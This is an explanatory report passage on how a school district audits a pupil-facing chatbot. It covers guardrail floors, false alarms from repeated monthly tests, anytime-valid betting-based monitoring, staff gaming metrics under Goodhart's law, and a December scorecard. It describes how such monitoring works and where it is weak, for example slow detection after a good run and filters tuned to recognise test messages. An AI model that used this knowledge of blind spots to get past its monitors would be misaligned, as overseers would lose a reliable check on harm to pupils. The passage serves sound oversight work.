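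The closest practical model comes from Spotify, where Schultzberg and colleagues work. Its rule is to recommend a product change only if at least one *success metric* improves, every *guardrail metric* holds, nothing gets significantly worse and the experiment was sound. For a guardrail to hold, the data must show that any decline is smaller than a set margin. Finding no evidence of harm isn't enough, because a small experiment will often miss real harm.

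The district can apply this strict test to new configurations, which may go live only when they meet every floor. Switching off a chatbot that pupils already rely on also has drawbacks, so for the current configuration, the district runs further checks when a result is unclear and acts when a floor is breached.

Strict floors can also block good changes. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that if a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has less than an 11% chance of passing them all. Avoiding this requires a larger sample for each test. With two guardrails and one success metric, the district would need about 2,400 pupils in each learning group instead of 1,570. The district should therefore set only a few floors.

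It also has to set limits it can check. If the limit on unsafe conversations were 0.1%, a month would pass only with no unsafe cases in 3,000, and configuration A would fail about 78% of the time. With a limit of 0.3%, a month could pass with up to three unsafe cases. A would then pass in about 93% of months, and B almost never would.

Unlike an index, a floor gives the district no reason to improve a metric further once the floor is met, so a rate of 0.29% could become permanent. The school board can tighten the floors each year, but it should do so openly, because how much harm to tolerate is a political choice as well as a technical one.

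### False alarms from repeated checks

If the district tests one metric every month and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

provided the tests are independent. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. An auditor who looks every day and stops at the first bad result breaks that condition.

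The district could use a stricter threshold of about 0.4% for each monthly test, which would keep the yearly chance of a false alarm near 5%. The samples would need to be about 75% larger to detect the same faults as reliably. Alternatively, the district could repeat a failed test on fresh data before acting. This would lower the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 3%, but a test that catches 80% of real faults would catch only 64% if it had to fail twice. After a serious incident, the district should act without waiting for a second result.

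*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that remain valid however often the auditor checks the results. Each test works as a series of bets. For example, an auditor starts with £1 and bets against the claim that at most 0.3% of conversations are unsafe. Each unsafe conversation in the random sample doubles the money, and each safe one reduces it by about 0.3%. If the claim is true, the auditor can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%. The district can therefore check the total every day and raise an alarm if it reaches £20.

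If the true rate is 1%, this takes about 760 conversations on average, or five school days. At 0.6%, it takes about 17 days. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the method needed as few as 20 observations to reach a conclusion, but rare harms take much longer.

The method can also be slow to detect when a chatbot gets worse after a good period, because the auditor's £1 shrinks to about a hundredth of a penny after 3,000 safe conversations. The district could restart at £1 after each configuration change, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues offer versions designed to detect changes partway through, and *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses restarts to monitor loan-risk models.

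Zhou and colleagues also explain why test messages can't replace the random sample. An auditor who deliberately looks for difficult cases can prove that a weakness exists, but can't estimate how often ordinary pupils encounter it. Passing such a test is reassuring only if the auditor would probably have found any existing weakness.

### When staff work to the measure

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Staff can improve the district's metrics without helping pupils. The filter manager can reduce wrongful blocks by blocking less of everything. A reviewer under pressure can record a serious case as moderate, and teachers can spend the week before the test on its likely questions.

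The paper recommends using several metrics and combining them with qualitative accounts. For the district, this could mean pairing measures that are hard to improve together. If wrongful blocks fall because the filter has become too lenient, the filter will also miss more test messages about danger. Someone outside the district can regrade a sample of incidents without seeing the original severity ratings, and the exam team can change the questions each term. Staff should also interview pupils, who may describe a problem that nobody thought to measure.

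These checks cost money, and each additional metric brings more false alarms. People may also learn to satisfy both measures in a pair, for instance by adjusting the filter to recognise the test messages. The district can make this harder by keeping some messages secret and replacing them regularly, but this makes results from different terms harder to compare.

### A one-page scorecard

This is the district's scorecard for December. Configuration 14 was in use all month, but the learning results cover the whole term, during which configurations 11 to 14 were in use. The interval for wrongful blocks accounts for some pupils sending several messages.

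| Metric | Latest result | Floor | Status | Owner | Action on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents (daily) | None confirmed | No confirmed case | Met | Safeguarding lead | Turn off the affected feature that day and investigate |
| Serious alerts read within 30 minutes (daily) | 59 of 60 | Every alert | Breached | Duty manager | Find the cause within two days and correct the rota |
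| Unsafe conversations (last 20 school days) | 0 of 3,000; upper bound 0.1% | Upper bound of 0.3% or less | Met | Head of digital learning | Return to the previous configuration |
| Test messages about danger (monthly and after every change) | 46 of 50 flagged | At least 45 flagged | Met | Filter manager | Undo the latest filter change |
| Gap in wrongful blocks (monthly) | 0.6 points (0.15 to 1.05) | 0.5 points or less | Unclear | Equality officer | Add exceptions or replace the filter |
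| Learning gain (termly) | 0.08 SD (0.01 to 0.15) | Lower bound above −0.05 SD | Met | Director of education | Suspend use in the subjects affected |
| Gap in learning gains (termly) | Pupils learning English gained 0.05 SD less (0.22 less to 0.12 more) | 0.10 SD or less | Unclear | Equality officer | Change the prompt or give teachers more training |

Learning must also meet a minimum, because a chatbot that leaves pupils knowing less isn't worth having, however safe it is. Above that minimum, the district looks for the largest learning gain.

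In January, the duty manager has to explain the late alert and correct the rota. The equality officer runs a paired test of the filter and combines the learning results with the next two terms' data, which should narrow that interval to about 0.1 standard deviations either side. Configuration 14 can stay in use meanwhile. The filter gap has to be resolved before the head of digital learning can introduce configuration 15. The school board can either wait for the summer results on the gap in learning gains or approve a limited trial and record its reasons.
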